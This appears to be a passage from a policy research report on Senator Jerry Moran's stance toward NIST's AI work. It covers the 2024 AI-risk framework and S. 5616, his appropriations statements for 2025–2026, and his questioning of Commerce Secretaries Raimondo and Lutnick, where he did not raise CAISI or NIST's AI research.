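In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Jack Reed, Moran described AI as an opportunity for innovation and "strategic advantage", but said the country had to reduce extreme risks to its security. He also wanted American companies to keep a competitive edge over the country's adversaries, and presented the framework as the start of a discussion. The announcement assigned oversight to "an agency or federal coordinating body" without naming one, and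 did not mention NIST.

The four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chose the Commerce Department in S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced on December 19. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the department, outside NIST, led by a Senate-confirmed official. That official would have had 90 days to review a new model and could have blocked its release.

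NIST would have had to support the new office by lending it at least one employee for a year or more and by helping with reporting procedures and with standards for red teaming and cybersecurity. Under a short section on the AI Safety Institute, NIST "may" offer the office and AI developers technical assistance and advice on reducing risks through the institute, and must report to Congress on what it has done. The Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes a stronger connection than that section provides, in which the bill would direct the new office to collaborate with the institute.

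In his statement on the bill, Moran repeated most of what he had said in April and added that the senators had taken advice from industry and government. He again did not mention NIST or the institute.

The bill shows that Moran was willing to give the institute a place in a larger system, but not that he wanted the institute itself to grow. It authorized $50 million for the new office, five times the ceiling on the institute's spending in 2024, and nothing for the institute. It might even have sidelined the institute, since AI companies would have cared most about the office that could stop a release. The bill expired about two weeks later, and the AI legislation database AGORA lists it as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

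### Statements on the spending bills

Moran's statements on the spending bills are much more general. The first came in July 2024, when the full committee approved the 2025 bill with its higher spending limit for the institute. He praised the bill for funding "research to stay ahead of China in cutting-edge science and technology", along with local police, space exploration and weather forecasting (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2024). He did not mention NIST, AI or the institute. His words could easily include NIST's AI research, but they fit the National Science Foundation at least as well, and the committee's list of highlights mentioned AI only under that agency.

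A year later, as chairman, he dropped the reference to China. In his statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Committee Approves FY 2026 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2025), he emphasized programs important to Kansas, such as weather coverage and help for local police, and thanked colleagues for supporting scientific research and economic competitiveness. He again did not mention NIST, AI or CAISI. Susan Collins of Maine, the full committee's chair, made the argument about competing with China in the same release. Moran's office published his statement with its own list of highlights in *Senate Appropriations Committee Passes Sen. Moran's FY2026 Commerce, Justice, & Science Appropriations*. The list left out NIST and mentioned AI only under the National Science Foundation.

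When the Senate passed the final 2026 act in January, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Congress Approves FY 2026 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2026) repeated Moran's July statement word for word. In a longer statement, the Office of Sen. Jerry Moran's *PASSED*, he said the package funded agencies that do important research, strengthen the economy and promote national security. He still did not name NIST, AI or CAISI.

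Below his statement, however, Moran's office listed NIST among the agencies the bill would fund to help maintain American leadership in fields such as quantum information science and AI. None of the three statements connects NIST with AI anywhere else, and the wording isn't Moran's, since the committee had described NIST's funding in the same terms the previous July. But his office chose to include the line this time, which suggests at least that it considered NIST's AI work worth advertising.

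In all three statements, Moran also takes credit for limiting spending. He supports research funding in general terms, but he doesn't say in any of them how much of the money should go to NIST or to AI.

### What Moran asked the Commerce secretaries

On May 15, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented her department's 2025 request to Shaheen and Moran. Her written testimony, *Statement of Gina M. Raimondo* (2024), contains only her side, so it doesn't show what Moran asked.

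Moran opened the June 4, 2025, hearing with Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, by listing the administration's proposed cuts, including $325 million from NIST, according to the transcript in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. He supported the effort to save money but warned against harming manufacturing jobs and exports. His example was the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the administration wanted to end. He later asked Lutnick what would replace the program's help for small firms, including aviation suppliers in Kansas.

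Moran was therefore defending the larger part of the proposed cut. He did not discuss the rest, which would have come from the account that pays for NIST's AI research.

The manufacturing program has some connection with AI. Friedman (2025), in *Commerce Secretary Lutnick defends plans to cut NIST manufacturing program*, reported that it helps companies use AI-driven tools. When Lutnick called the program outdated because new manufacturing technology relies on AI, Moran replied that he hoped the full budget would show how small manufacturers would get the latest technology. But helping a factory use AI differs from testing AI systems or writing standards for them, and Moran did not ask about testing or standards, or mention CAISI.

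Van Hollen was the main senator to raise staff cuts. He said he and Moran had written to Lutnick on March 27 to ask for the department's layoff and reorganization plans. They had received no answer by the hearing, more than two months later. The letter covered the whole department, which would have included NIST's staff. Moran's own remarks on staffing concerned the National Weather Service. He thanked Lutnick for lifting a hiring freeze on forecasting offices and described a bill he had introduced to permanently exempt weather staff from such freezes. He did not mention the job losses at NIST.

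He was more persistent about the department's missing spending plan. He raised it at the beginning and again at the end, when he asked Lutnick to take the words "spend plan" back to his staff and see if they could find it.

In 2026 Moran focused mainly on broadband. He led a hearing on it in February and raised it again on April 22 at the hearing on the 2027 request, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). According to the transcript, Rev's *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*, Van Hollen objected to a proposed 54 percent cut to NIST. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify the cuts to NIST's research, and Reed asked about its quantum work. Lutnick told Coons that measurement science would be safe and that the cuts would fall on work outside NIST's core purpose.

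After Coons's questions, Moran commented only on the manufacturing program. Lutnick had blamed its problems on critical findings by the department's inspector general, so Moran planned to invite the inspector general to brief the subcommittee and then fix whatever was wrong. He asked nothing about NIST's AI research or about CAISI, despite the upheaval over CAISI's director that month. His office's account of the hearing, *Chairman Moran Leads Appropriations Subcommittee Hearing with Commerce Secretary Lutnick*, covers broadband, weather satellites, forecasting staff and a pilot training program in Kansas, but not NIST.

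This is weak evidence of opposition, because a chairman can raise an office's problems privately or through his staff, and hearing time is short. Moran also used some of that time to ask how the Bureau of Industry and Security was spending a $44 million increase for export controls. When Lutnick described hiring people to stop the theft of American chips and other technology, Moran said he wanted to help and told Lutnick to "store away the fact." He has made no comparable offer for CAISI at these hearings.
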